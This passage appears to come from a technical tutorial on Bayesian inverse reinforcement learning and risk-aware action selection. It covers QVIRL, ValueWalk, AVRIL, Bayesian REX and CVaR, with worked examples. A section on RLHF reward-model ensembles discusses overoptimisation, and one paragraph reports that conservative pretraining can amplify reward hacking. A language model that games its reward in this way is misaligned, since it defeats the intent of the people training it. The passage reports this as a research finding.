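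**Encoder and kernel.** A neural network, the encoder, takes a state and an action and outputs the mean of the action value, its standard deviation, and an embedding (a list of four numbers in the experiments). A kernel function converts the distance between two embeddings into a correlation, close to 1 for nearby embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones. Multiplying the correlation by the two standard deviations gives the covariance. The method can compute covariances for any batch of state-action pairs without storing the full covariance matrix, which would have 250 billion entries for the 500,000 state-action pairs of the off-road map. This kind of kernel never gives a negative correlation, so the Gaussian cannot represent two action values that move in opposite directions.

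The posterior needs to include the covariances between action values. Because of potential shaping, demonstrations can determine the difference between two action values quite precisely while leaving both values uncertain. For example, suppose two action values each have a standard deviation of 2 and their means differ by 1. If they are independent, their difference has a standard deviation of 2.8, and the action with the lower mean has a 36% chance of being the better one. If their correlation is 0.9, the standard deviation of the difference is 0.9 and that chance is 13%. The Bellman equation also ties the value of an action to the values in the next state, so action values along a path rise and fall together.

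**Clark's approximation.** To compare its Gaussian with the prior, QVIRL has to convert action values into rewards with the same rearranged Bellman equation as ValueWalk. The difficulty is the maximum over the next actions, because the maximum of two Gaussian variables is not Gaussian. In 1961 Charles Clark published exact formulas for its mean and variance. For variables A and B with means μ and standard deviations σ, the formulas use the standard deviation a of their difference and the gap α between their means, measured in units of a:

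a² = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2Cov(A, B), α = (μ_A − μ_B)/a

E[max(A, B)] = μ_A Φ(α) + μ_B Φ(−α) + a φ(α)

E[max(A, B)²] = (μ_A² + σ_A²)Φ(α) + (μ_B² + σ_B²)Φ(−α) + (μ_A + μ_B)a φ(α)

Φ(α) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below α, and φ(α) is its density there.

We can try this on the table of five samples from the background section. There the track has a mean of 5.06 and a variance of 0.87, driving straight has a mean of 4.20 and a variance of 4.56, and their covariance is 0.61. This gives a² = 0.87 + 4.56 − 1.22 = 4.21, so a = 2.05 and α = 0.86/2.05 = 0.42. Then Φ(α) = 0.66, φ(α) = 0.365, and

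E[max] = 5.06 × 0.66 + 4.20 × 0.34 + 2.05 × 0.365 = 5.52

The formula for the square gives a standard deviation of 1.23. Taking the larger value in each of the five rows gives a mean of 5.56 and a standard deviation of 1.08. The Gaussian calculation therefore comes close, even though there are few samples and their distribution is far from Gaussian.

With more than two actions, QVIRL takes the maximum of the first two, replaces it with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance, then takes the maximum of that Gaussian and the next action's value, and so on. This replacement is the approximate step. *Expectation Propagation on the Maximum of Correlated Normal Variables* (2009) notes that matching the mean and variance gives the closest Gaussian in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Clark also showed that the covariance of the maximum with any other variable is a weighted average of the covariances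 of A and B with that variable. The weights are Φ(α) and Φ(−α), here 66% for the track and 34% for driving straight.

*Propagating Elevation-Map Uncertainty Through the Contact Maximum in Closed Form* (Kučera and Zimmermann, 2026) measured the errors of this method on a different problem, estimating the height of a rover's wheel. The wheel rests on the highest point beneath it, so its height is a maximum over uncertain terrain heights. Changing the order of the comparisons shifted the typical mean by less than 0.1%, and the standard deviation of each single maximum was typically within 1.4% of the true value. But for the cost of a path, which combines many maxima, the standard deviation came out 3.5–6.1% too low, mostly because the method underestimated the dependence between the maxima. QVIRL also combines many maxima, so it may have the same bias, though nobody has shown this. A standard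 deviation that is too small would make a cautious policy less cautious.

A simpler alternative is to use only the action with the highest mean. At the fork this gives 5.06 instead of 5.52, which would make the inferred reward one step earlier too high by 0.9 × 0.46 = 0.41. The error in the value shrinks as the means move apart, from 0.4a when they are equal to less than 0.01a when they are 2a apart. Bajgar and colleagues found that this version works well in most cases, and they recommend starting with it when reimplementing the method.

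Once the maximum is a Gaussian, the reward is too. Suppose the encoder gives the action of driving up to the fork a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 1.2. The mean reward for that action is 4.0 − 0.9 × 5.52 = −0.97. If the action value and the value at the fork have a correlation of 0.95, the standard deviation of the reward is 0.38. Ignoring the correlation would give 1.63, more than four times the correct value.

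**The approximate likelihood.** QVIRL also needs the probability of each demonstrated action, averaged over the Gaussian. This average has no exact formula. QVIRL uses an approximation from Lu, Ie and Sha (2020), in *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation*, which shrinks the difference between two means when the difference is uncertain:

p(a | s) ≈ 1 / Σ exp(−β(μ_a − μ_a′) / √(1 + 3β²v/π²))

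The sum runs over all actions a′, including a itself. The variance of the difference between the two action values is v, and π is the number 3.14. At the fork with β = 1, the means differ by 0.86 and v is 4.21. The probability of taking the track is then 0.64, compared with 0.70 if the means were certain and 0.59 if we average over the five rows. With three or more actions, the approximate probabilities may not add up to one, so Lu and colleagues rescale them. QVIRL's formula omits this step. Bajgar and colleagues also tried sampling the action values during training, but it was slower and gave worse policies.

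**The loss.** Training adjusts the network to minimise a sum of two parts:

loss = −Σ log p(a | s) + KL(implied reward distribution, prior)

The first part is small when the Gaussian makes the demonstrated actions probable. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as the implied distribution over rewards moves away from the prior. It keeps the rewards plausible and stops the spread from shrinking without evidence.

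In the first part, QVIRL takes the logarithm of the average probability, whereas standard variational inference averages the logarithm of the probability. For the choice of the track in the five rows, the standard version gives −0.73 and QVIRL's gives −0.52, so QVIRL penalises a wide spread of action values less.

On a small grid, the designers can compute the second part over all states and actions, and Bayes' theorem fixes the balance between the two parts. In continuous problems, they can compute it only on batches of data and must choose its weight. A larger weight keeps the posterior closer to the prior.

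**Data away from the expert's path.** The network gives a mean and a standard deviation for any state, but the loss constrains them only where there is data. If all the data comes from the expert, the spread elsewhere is extrapolated, and a cautious policy relies on that spread most in states the expert avoided. Bajgar and colleagues therefore recommend adding auxiliary transitions from the learner's own attempts, other recorded behaviour or random actions. These transitions need neither reward labels nor an expert, since the rearranged Bellman equation holds for any action. They enter only the second part of the loss, which pulls the implied rewards towards the prior unless the demonstrations support different values.

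The ValueWalk paper shows how much a model of the environment can help in estimating rewards for states the expert never visits. In a grid of nine states, the expert never entered an obstacle with a reward of −30. ValueWalk used the known dynamics to infer that the expert had avoided a shorter route through the obstacle, so nearly all its samples gave the obstacle a lower reward than the two tiles below it. A version of AVRIL trained only on the demonstrations gave the obstacle about the same reward as most other states.

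### AVRIL: a distribution over rewards but not over action values

AVRIL (Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning), which Chan and van der Schaar designed for settings such as hospitals where a learner cannot experiment, trains two networks together. One outputs a mean and a variance for the reward. The other outputs a single number for each action value. The training objective, to be maximised, has three terms:

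- the log probability of the demonstrated actions, computed from the single action values;
- minus the divergence between the reward distribution and the prior;
- λ times the log probability, under the reward distribution, of the reward that the action values imply, Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the demonstrator's next action.

The third term ties the two networks together, and λ sets how tightly. Chan and van der Schaar acknowledge that no single set of action values can reflect a whole distribution over rewards, so they aim for a policy that reflects the expected reward. This works for imitation, and on held-out hospital records AVRIL matched 89% of the doctors' decisions about ventilation.

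Risk-averse choice depends on how uncertain each action's value is, but AVRIL outputs only a single value per action. At the fork, it might output 5.06 for the track and 4.20 for driving straight. From these numbers, we can't tell that the value of driving straight could be as low as 1.0, while that of the track could only be as low as 4.3, so we can't subtract a penalty for spread or compare worst cases.

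The designers could sample rewards from AVRIL's other network and solve the planning problem for each sample, as Bajgar and colleagues did in their grid experiments. This requires known dynamics and the computation that AVRIL was meant to avoid. The samples would also miss correlations between rewards, because AVRIL gives each reward a variance but no covariances, and this can make a path look much safer than it is. For example, if a path crosses ten cells of the same uncertain terrain, and each cell's reward has a standard deviation of 1, the total has a standard deviation of 3.2 if the errors are independent but 10 if they are identical.

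The reward variances are doubtful too, because they are tied to action values that have no uncertainty. Suppose the prior for a reward has mean 0 and variance 1, and the action values always imply a reward of exactly 0. The objective is then largest when the variance is 1 − λ, however many demonstrations there are. The designers' choice of λ therefore determines the variance, which should depend on the evidence. In experiments by Bajgar and colleagues, a small change in λ could make the distribution collapse almost to a point or return to the prior.

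### Preferences, ensembles and further demonstrations

Demonstrations are not the only evidence about a reward. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, use comparisons between recorded trajectories. Their method, Bayesian REX, assumes that the probability of preferring one trajectory to another depends on the total reward of each:

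P(j preferred to i) = exp(βR(j)) / (exp(βR(i)) + exp(βR(j)))

For the fork, the undiscounted total for the track is −1 − 1 + 10 = 8. The total through the grass is also 8 if the grass reward is −2, but 4 if it is −6. With β = 1, someone would prefer the track with probability 0.50 if the grass reward is −2 and 0.98 if it is −6. Observing one such preference therefore raises the probability that the grass reward is −6 from 50% to 66%. This calculation requires no planning because it only adds up rewards along existing trajectories.

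Brown and colleagues handle video games by first training a network that describes each screen with 64 features. They then freeze the network and treat the reward as a weighted sum of the features. The features of each trajectory need to be added up only once, so testing a new set of weights takes very little computation. With 66 preferences, drawing 100,000 samples took about five minutes on a laptop. The standard approach solves a planning problem for each sample and would have taken more than ten hours on a graphics processor to draw one. However, the posterior covers only combinations of the frozen features, so no sampled reward will penalise something harmful that the network has not learned to recognise.

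Bayesian REX also gives action values for a fixed policy rather than optimal ones. One can estimate the expected total of each feature after each action under that policy, and multiplying these totals by each sampled set of weights gives a posterior over Qπ. A posterior over Q* would still require planning for each sample.

Which evidence is better depends on the demonstrator. Brown and colleagues found that, in small random grids, ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning did significantly better than Bayesian REX when there were more than five optimal demonstrations and Bayesian REX had to generate its own rankings. Bayesian REX always did better when the demonstrations were flawed but ranked.

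Another common way to estimate uncertainty is to train an ensemble of value networks from different random starting points and treat their outputs as samples from the posterior. Lu and colleagues describe an ensemble's average prediction as an approximation to an average over a distribution of models. This is a Bayesian average if that distribution is the posterior, but ordinary ensemble training doesn't guarantee that it is. Each network is trained to find a single best fit, so the ensemble may leave out rewards that fit slightly worse but are still plausible. Demonstrations also don't determine the overall level of the action values, so the level each network learns can depend on its starting point. Training compute and storage grow with the number of networks. An ensemble is easy to add to an existing system, but designers need to check its spread before treating it as a posterior.

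When the posterior is too wide to be useful, the designers can request more demonstrations where they would help most. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues choose the starting state whose demonstration should reveal most about how much the current policy loses in each state. They show that choosing the state where the demonstrator's actions seem least predictable can be a mistake. One of their grids has a "jail" state with no exit, so all actions there are equally good and the demonstrator chooses at random. Repeated demonstrations don't make these actions more predictable, so a learner using this rule can keep requesting demonstrations from the jail forever.

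### Choosing a method

The reported computing times come from different machines and tasks, so only large differences between them are meaningful. The figures for the 144-state grid are the time per effective sample multiplied by 1,000.

| Method | What it provides | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | Samples of rewards and Q* | 68 hours for 144 states |
| ValueWalk | Samples of rewards and Q* | 13 minutes for 144 states; 2–19 hours for simple control tasks |
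| QVIRL | Joint Gaussian over Q*, and the implied rewards | 2–15 minutes for grids and control tasks; 1.5 hours for Pong and 7 hours for Space Invaders |
| AVRIL | Distribution over rewards, single action values | 1–5 minutes for simple control tasks |
| Bayesian REX | Samples of rewards | 5 minutes for Atari games, plus training the features |

For problems with up to a few hundred states and known dynamics, ValueWalk is the best choice. It makes no assumption about the shape of the posterior, and its samples can be used directly to compute any measure of risk. PolicyWalk is mainly useful as an independent check on very small problems, where the two methods gave matching results.

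For continuous states described by a few numbers, ValueWalk is possible if hours of computation are acceptable, while QVIRL takes minutes. For images, QVIRL is the only one of these methods that gives a joint posterior over optimal action values. QVIRL needs a simulator or other data from outside the demonstrations for its uncertainty to be meaningful in unfamiliar states. Bayesian REX is better suited to cases where people can rank behaviour but not demonstrate it well. AVRIL is fast and needs no simulator, but it is a poor basis for a cautious policy.

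The main risk of using QVIRL for cautious planning is that its posterior is Gaussian. A Gaussian is symmetric, but ValueWalk's samples for the obstacle with a reward of −30 were strongly skewed. If the true posterior has a long tail of bad values, a Gaussian with the right mean and variance can still understate the worst cases. Designers can check for such a tail by running ValueWalk on a small version of their task before relying on QVIRL for the full one.

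## From posterior samples to a choice of action: sampling, averaging and measures of risk

ValueWalk and similar methods produce a table of posterior samples, but the robot still needs a rule for choosing an action from it. Several obvious rules use the whole posterior but don't protect against the worst samples.

The shortcut from the discussion of reward uncertainty is a good test case. It is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and −40 with probability 0.1, while the detour is always worth 4.

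### Acting on one random sample

The simplest rule, usually called Thompson sampling, is to draw one row at random and take the best action in it. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014) also calls it probability matching, because it picks each action with the posterior probability that the action is optimal. The shortcut is optimal with probability 0.9, so the robot takes it 90% of the time. As with voting between hypotheses, the size of the possible loss does not affect the choice.

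Guo, Ho and Singh (2025), in *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process*, compute a posterior over Q* from observed rewards and choose a policy from one sample at a time so that the agent explores. An action with an uncertain value sometimes has the highest sampled value, so the agent tries it, and the resulting reward narrows the posterior. In short tasks the agent can follow one sampled policy to the end, which lets it reach distant unexplored states that offer little reward on the way.

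This benefit mostly disappears when the reward comes from demonstrations. The robot usually receives no reward signal as it drives, so it doesn't learn how bad the ground is by crossing it. Drawing a new sample at every step also increases the chance of an unlikely mistake happening at some point in a run. Suppose a harmful action looks best in 5% of samples, and the robot faces 20 such choices in a run. With a new sample each time, the chance that it takes the harmful action at least once is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

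### Averaging values and averaging policies

Averaging each column ignores the spread and gives the risk-neutral choice, the shortcut. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example in which such a rule chooses the much less certain of two actions because that action's estimated reward is slightly higher.

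One can also average policies instead of values, by computing the softmax policy for each row, with probabilities proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)), and averaging these probabilities over the rows. The average predicts what the demonstrator would do, and QVIRL computes it for that purpose. It is a poor rule for acting, because a probability cannot fall below zero, however bad the action is. With β = 1, the softmax policy takes the shortcut with probability 0.998 in the good rows and almost never in the bad one. The average is 0.90, and again it would be the same if the bad case were a thousand times worse.

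Averaging policies can also make an inferior action more attractive when its value is uncertain. Suppose one action is worse than another by 2 on average. QVIRL's approximate likelihood from the previous section gives the probability of taking it as

p = 1/(1 + exp(2/√(1 + 3v/π²)))

where v is the variance of the difference between the two values and β is 1.

| Standard deviation of the difference | Probability of the worse action |
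|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.34 |

The exact average in the last row is about 0.35. Bajgar and colleagues checked the approximation against 10,000 random draws for two actions and found it reasonably good, though less accurate when the correlation between the values was low. As the standard deviation grows, averaging the softmax moves the probability of choosing each action towards one half. Uncertainty about the better action has the same effect, because uncertainty enters the formula only through the variance of the difference between the two values. When the worse action is the uncertain one, the robot therefore takes more risk as its uncertainty grows.

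The bias is stronger if one averages exp(βQ*) over the posterior before turning the results into probabilities. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that this amounts to replacing each uncertain value with a number above its mean, which is μ + βσ²/2 for a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ². With β = 1, an action with a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 5 would count as −2 + 12.5 = 10.5, and the robot would almost always choose it over an action worth 0 for certain.

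### Measures of risk on ten samples

A measure of risk turns each column of the table into a single score, and the robot takes the action with the highest score. Writing X for the value of an action over the posterior, the common ones are:

- **Deviation penalty:** the mean of X minus k standard deviations.
- **Quantile criterion (VaR, value at risk):** the highest value that X reaches or exceeds with a stated probability, such as 80%.
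- **Tail average (CVaR, conditional value at risk):** the average of X over the worst share α of the posterior.
- **Entropic risk:** −τ log E[exp(−X/τ)], where the temperature τ has the same units as the reward.
- **Worst case:** the lowest value of X in any sample.

To compare them, we can add a middle route and write down ten equally likely samples. The shortcut is worth 10 in nine samples and −40 in one. The middle route is worth 8 in five samples and 1 in the other five, and the detour is worth 4 in all ten. The means are 5, 4.5 and 4, and the standard deviations are 15, 3.5 and 0.

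| Measure | Shortcut | Middle route | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 4.5 | 4 | Shortcut |
| Deviation penalty, k = 0.1 | 3.5 | 4.15 | 4 | Middle route |
| Deviation penalty, k = 1 | −10 | 1 | 4 | Detour |
| VaR, 80% probability | 10 | 1 | 4 | Shortcut |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | −40 | 1 | 4 | Detour |
| Entropic risk, τ = 100 | 3.7 | 4.4 | 4 | Middle route |
| Entropic risk, τ = 1 | −37.7 | 1.7 | 4 | Detour |
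| Worst case | −40 | 1 | 4 | Detour |

VaR gives the shortcut a score of 10 because nine in ten samples reach that value, and the tenth does not affect the score. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) gives a more extreme example. One controller has a cost of 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Another has a cost of 1, 1.99 or ten billion, with the same probabilities. VaR, here the smallest cost that a controller exceeds with at most 30% probability, favours the second controller because its value is 1.99 and the first controller's is 2.

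VaR can also change abruptly. The shortcut's VaR is 10 at 90% probability, but it drops to −40 at 91%, or if one more of the ten samples is bad. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, point out that finding the policy with the best VaR under uncertain rewards is NP-hard, and use CVaR instead.

When αN is a whole number, computing CVaR from N equally likely samples only requires sorting them and averaging the worst αN. Otherwise one sample counts in part. With ten samples and α = 0.25, the shortcut's CVaR is (−40 + 10 + 0.5 × 10)/2.5 = −10. An equivalent formula, which Brown and colleagues use because it suits standard optimisation software, covers every case:

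CVaR(X) = max over c of { c − E[max(0, c − X)]/α }

The number c is a threshold, and the expectation is the average shortfall below it. In the same example, the best threshold is 10. The average shortfall is 0.1 × 50 = 5, which again gives 10 − 5/0.25 = −10.

For a Gaussian posterior such as QVIRL's, the deviation penalty, VaR and CVaR all subtract k standard deviations from the mean and differ only in k. VaR at 80% probability has k = 0.84, and CVaR at α = 0.1 has k = 1.75. The penalty of two standard deviations that Bajgar and colleagues used in their small gridworld corresponds to averaging over the worst 6% of the posterior. These equivalences fail for skewed posteriors. The shortcut's CVaR at α = 0.1 is −40, but a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation has a CVaR of −21.

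### When a measure prefers an action that is always worse

Suppose there are two equally likely reward functions. Action A is worth 0 under one and 10 under the other, while action B is worth 0.5 and 16. B is better in both cases, so no sensible rule should choose A. A has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5, and B has a mean of 8.25 and a standard deviation of 7.75. If each action's score is its mean minus k standard deviations, then with k = 2, A scores −5 and B scores −7.25, so the deviation penalty selects A.

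This happens because the standard deviation counts deviations above the mean as well as below it. Raising one sample raises the mean, but it can raise the penalty by more. The mean minus the penalty then falls, which happens if the sample already lies more than 1/k standard deviations above the mean. With N equally likely samples, no sample can lie more than √(N − 1) standard deviations above the mean, so raising a sample is certain never to lower the result only if k is at most 1/√(N − 1). This limit is 1 for two samples, 0.33 for ten and 0.014 for 5,000, though larger values of k often do no harm.

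Subtracting the variance has the same defect. Majumdar and Pavone compare a controller that costs 1, 2, 3 or 4, each with probability one quarter, with another that costs 2, 2, 3 or 4. The first never has a higher cost than the second and sometimes has a lower one. Adding the variance to the mean cost gives 3.75 for the first and about 3.44 for the second, so a robot that minimises this sum picks the second.

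The problem does not arise if the action values are jointly Gaussian. The difference between two such values is also Gaussian, so it can be positive in every case only if it is constant. If it is constant, the two actions have the same standard deviation, and the penalty cannot reverse their order. The deviation penalty is therefore safer with QVIRL's output than with raw samples from a skewed posterior.

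Penalising only deviations below the mean partly fixes this. The root-mean-square shortfall below the mean is 3.5 for A and 5.5 for B. Subtracting it once from the mean gives 1.5 for A and 2.8 for B, which correctly ranks B higher. Subtracting it twice gives −2.1 and −2.7, which again wrongly ranks A higher.

Ranking actions by CVaR avoids this mistake at every α. If B is at least as good as A in every sample, then B's worst value is at least as high as A's worst, its second-worst at least as high as A's second-worst, and so on. B's average over any number of the worst values is therefore at least as high as A's. In the example with α = 0.5, A scores 0 and B scores 0.5. CVaR can still give two actions the same score when one is better. For example, B would tie with A if B were worth 0 and 16. Giving the mean a small weight in the score breaks such ties.

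Majumdar and Pavone propose six properties that a robot's measure of risk should have, and they check the common measures against them. Three of the properties matter most for choosing among action values:

| Measure | Never prefers an action that is worse in every sample | Same choice if all rewards double | Never penalises combining two separate risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation penalty | No | Yes | Yes |
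| VaR | Yes | Yes | No |
| CVaR | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Entropic risk | Yes | Only if τ doubles too | No |
| Worst case | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The middle column matters for inferred rewards because their scale can be largely arbitrary. With τ = 20, the middle route has an entropic risk score of 4.2, higher than the detour's. If every reward doubles and τ stays at 20, the middle route scores 7.8 and the detour 8, so the robot switches to the detour even though the problem is the same.

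Two robots that each take a shortcut over a different patch of ground, with independent rewards, illustrate the last column. VaR at 90% probability gives each shortcut a score of 10, or 20 in total. The probability that both patches are good is only 0.81, so the VaR of the combined value is −30. CVaR at α = 0.1 gives −40 for each shortcut, or −80 in total, and −35 for the two together. The CVaR result is more sensible, because both patches are bad only one time in a hundred. Majumdar and Pavone doubt that this property matters for low-level control, where a robot cannot perform the parts of its task separately. For a robot that chooses a single route, the first two columns are the relevant ones.

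### Entropic risk as protection against a wrong posterior

Entropic risk measures how good an action would be if the posterior were somewhat wrong in the direction that most lowers the action's value.

Let the posterior give sample i the probability pᵢ and the action the value xᵢ. Imagine an opponent who may replace the probabilities by others, qᵢ, to make the action look as bad as possible. The opponent pays for every change, at a price of τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior, which is Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ). The opponent therefore minimises

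Σ qᵢxᵢ + τ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ)

subject to the probabilities summing to one. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one sample to another must make no difference, so xᵢ + τ log(qᵢ/pᵢ) must be the same for every sample. This gives

qᵢ = pᵢ exp(−xᵢ/τ)/C, where C = Σ pᵢ exp(−xᵢ/τ)

The opponent thus shifts probability towards low values. Taking the logarithm of qᵢ/pᵢ gives −xᵢ/τ − log C. Substituting this into the expression above cancels the terms in xᵢ and leaves −τ log C, which is the entropic risk.

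The score cannot exceed the mean, because the opponent could leave the posterior unchanged and incur no penalty. When τ is large, the penalty for changing the posterior is heavy, so the score stays close to the mean. As τ shrinks, the penalty weakens and the opponent shifts nearly all the probability to the worst sample. For the shortcut, the opponent raises the probability of the bad case from 10% to 15% at τ = 100, to 94% at τ = 10 and to almost exactly 100% at τ = 1.

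CVaR has a similar interpretation, except that the opponent faces no penalty and may multiply the probability of any sample by at most 1/α. At α = 0.5, the bad case can become twice as probable. The shortcut's average is then 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0, which equals the average of its five worst samples. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024), a survey, describes the general result that every coherent risk measure, a broad class that includes CVaR, is an average under the worst distribution in some fixed set. Entropic value at risk is also coherent. It limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of penalizing it, which removes the dependence on the units of reward.

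This interpretation partly answers the objection that a designer who distrusts a probability should simply correct it. Correcting it requires knowing whether it is too high or too low. The opponent instead chooses worst-case probabilities separately for each action, so there may be no single corrected posterior under which all the scores are ordinary averages. The protection is limited because the opponent can only change the probabilities of samples in the table, so a harmful reward that no sample contains still has probability zero.

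### Ensembles of reward models for language models

Developers of language models face the same choice of rule. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to score answers from those comparisons, and training adjusts the language model to produce answers with high scores. Strong optimisation finds answers that the reward model overrates. One defence is to train several reward models and treat their scores as samples from a posterior.

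Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the reward models' scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. They point out that the mean is not cautious, because one model that overrates a bad answer can raise its mean above that of a good one. If four models score a bad answer at 1 and the fifth scores it at 20, the mean is 4.8, which beats a good answer that all five score at 4. Taking the minimum would give the bad answer 1 and the good answer 4, so the good answer would win.

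Coste and colleagues used five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. A much larger reward model, with 7 billion parameters, stood in for human judgement. They generated up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and picked the one with the best combined score. When they flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate human disagreement, picking by the mean eventually led to worse answers as the number of candidates grew, but picking by the minimum or with the variance penalty did not.

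The cautious rules were less effective when Coste and colleagues trained the language model on the scores. They reduced the decline, but preventing it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original model. With a single reward model, that penalty had to be 20 times larger, and the language model performed noticeably worse.

Hahami and colleagues show that all three rules are forms of entropic risk. The mean is the limit for large τ and the minimum is the limit for small τ. The variance penalty comes from expanding the formula in powers of 1/τ:

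entropic risk = μ − σ²/(2τ) + κ₃/(6τ²) − …

The third term contains κ₃, the average cubed deviation from the mean, which is negative when the distribution has a long lower tail. For a Gaussian, all terms after the variance term are zero, so a variance penalty with weight 1/(2τ) is exact. In RLHF, τ can be set equal to the existing coefficient that keeps the language model close to the original. Hahami and colleagues do this for simplicity, but note that the two numbers serve different purposes and need not be equal.

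The Gaussian formula can be badly wrong for other distributions. For the shortcut at τ = 1, the exact entropic risk is −40 − log 0.1 = −37.7. The Gaussian formula gives 5 − 225/2 = −107.5, which is far below the worst sample, so no reweighting of the samples could produce it. Hahami and colleagues show the same effect with ten reward models, of which eight rate an answer highly and two flag it. At τ = 10 the formula is not cautious enough, giving −6.2 for the shortcut when the exact value is −17.6.

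Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the Gaussian formula as the default for small ensembles, because these give poor estimates of anything beyond the mean. The relative error of a variance estimated from K Gaussian samples is about √(2/(K − 1)), which is 71% for five models. Reducing it to 10% would take about 200 models. The later terms in the expansion are even harder to estimate.

That argument is reasonable if the scores are roughly Gaussian, but it doesn't make five samples sufficient. If each model independently had a 10% chance of noticing a flaw, as with the shortcut's bad case, all five would miss it 59% of the time, and then every rule would give the same overoptimistic score. Models trained on the same data are likely to miss the same flaws, which would raise that figure. With thousands of samples from ValueWalk, there is little reason to use the Gaussian formula, because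 the exact one is just as easy to compute. For heavy-tailed distributions, Hahami and colleagues suggest CVaR, because a single extreme sample can dominate the exponential.

Other methods apply caution without a small ensemble of reward models. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, compute a confidence interval for each answer's reward, allowing for annotators who differ in reliability, and pick the answer with the highest lower bound. They prove that the expected gap in reward between this answer and the best available one shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts from the reward a multiple of an uncertainty estimate designed to flag answers unlike those on which the reward model is accurate.

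Instead of using a reward model, Barla and colleagues train several language models on separate parts of the preference data and base each answer's probability on the lowest probability that any of the models assigns to it. Generating an answer takes longer when the models disagree. In tests on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, this approach performed better than training a single model with the standard method.

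*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) examines language models that developers first train conservatively on fixed data, keeping them close to a reference model, and then train further on new answers. The paper reports that more caution in the first stage, which developers often assume makes the second stage safer, can amplify reward hacking when the second stage reaches answers far from the reward model's training data.

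### Setting the risk level

Every measure except the mean and the worst case has a parameter that someone must choose. For the worst case, the number of samples acts as that parameter. With a Gaussian posterior, the lowest of 5 samples lies on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 1,000 lies 3.2 below it. A robot that uses the worst case therefore becomes more cautious when its designers draw more samples, even though the posterior has not changed.

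**Severity of the worst outcome.** Brown and colleagues contrast a car that meets an unknown object on the road with a vacuum cleaner that meets an unknown pattern on the floor. The car should treat the object as a hazard, but a mistake by the vacuum cleaner would do little harm. A fixed α does not by itself distinguish these cases. Suppose the bad ground would only delay the robot, so that the shortcut is worth 3 in the bad case instead of −40 and its mean is 9.3. CVaR at α = 0.1 still compares only the worst tenth of each action's values, which is 3 for the shortcut and 4 for the detour. The robot therefore takes the detour, giving up a gain of 6 in nine cases out of ten to avoid a loss of 1 in the tenth.

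Designers can avoid this by choosing α according to how much the posterior might understate the probability of the bad case. To guard against understatement by a factor of two, they would set α = 0.5. The shortcut then scores 8.6 when the bad case is a delay, so the robot takes it, and 0 when the bad case is −40, so the robot avoids it.

For entropic risk, the opponent multiplies the odds of the bad case by exp(d/τ), where d is the gap between the good and the bad value. To double the odds for the shortcut, where the gap is 50, τ should be 50/log 2, or about 72. The same τ changes the odds less when the gap is smaller, so it produces little caution about a delay. τ is therefore difficult to set unless the rewards have a meaningful scale.

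A small α is useful only if the table contains enough bad samples to average. With ten samples and α = 0.1, the tail is a single sample. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 samples in an experiment with α = 0.01, which left 20 in the tail. The reference posteriors of Bajgar and colleagues had 500 samples in the worst 10%. If the samples come from a random walk, designers should count effective samples rather than raw ones.

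The sampled tail must also include the rare outcomes that matter. An outcome with probability 1% is missing from 100 independent samples 37% of the time, and from 300 samples 5% of the time. As a rule of thumb, seeing an outcome of probability p at least once with 95% confidence takes about 3/p samples. Estimating its probability takes many more. If computation allows only a few hundred samples, a tail estimate at a level such as α = 0.01 uses only two or three of them, and a larger α gives a more reliable ranking of actions.

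**Sweeping the level.** Once the samples exist, it takes little computation to score a handful of actions at many levels and see where the choice changes. For the ten samples above, the choices are:

| Measure | Shortcut | Middle route | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation penalty | k below 0.04 | k from 0.04 to 0.14 | k above 0.14 |
| VaR | Probability up to 90% | Never | Probability above 90% |
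| CVaR | α above 0.83 | Never | α below 0.83 |
| Entropic risk | τ above 226 | τ from 12 to 226 | τ below 12 |
| Weighted average of the mean and CVaR at α = 0.1 | Weight on the mean above 0.99 | Weight from 0.86 to 0.99 | Weight below 0.86 |

A designer using CVaR doesn't need to decide between α = 0.05 and α = 0.5, because both select the detour. The choice changes at α = 0.83, which corresponds to raising the bad case's probability from 10% to 12%, the same small rise that removes the shortcut's lead in the mean. The middle route is never the best under CVaR alone, but it is when the score also gives weight to the mean.

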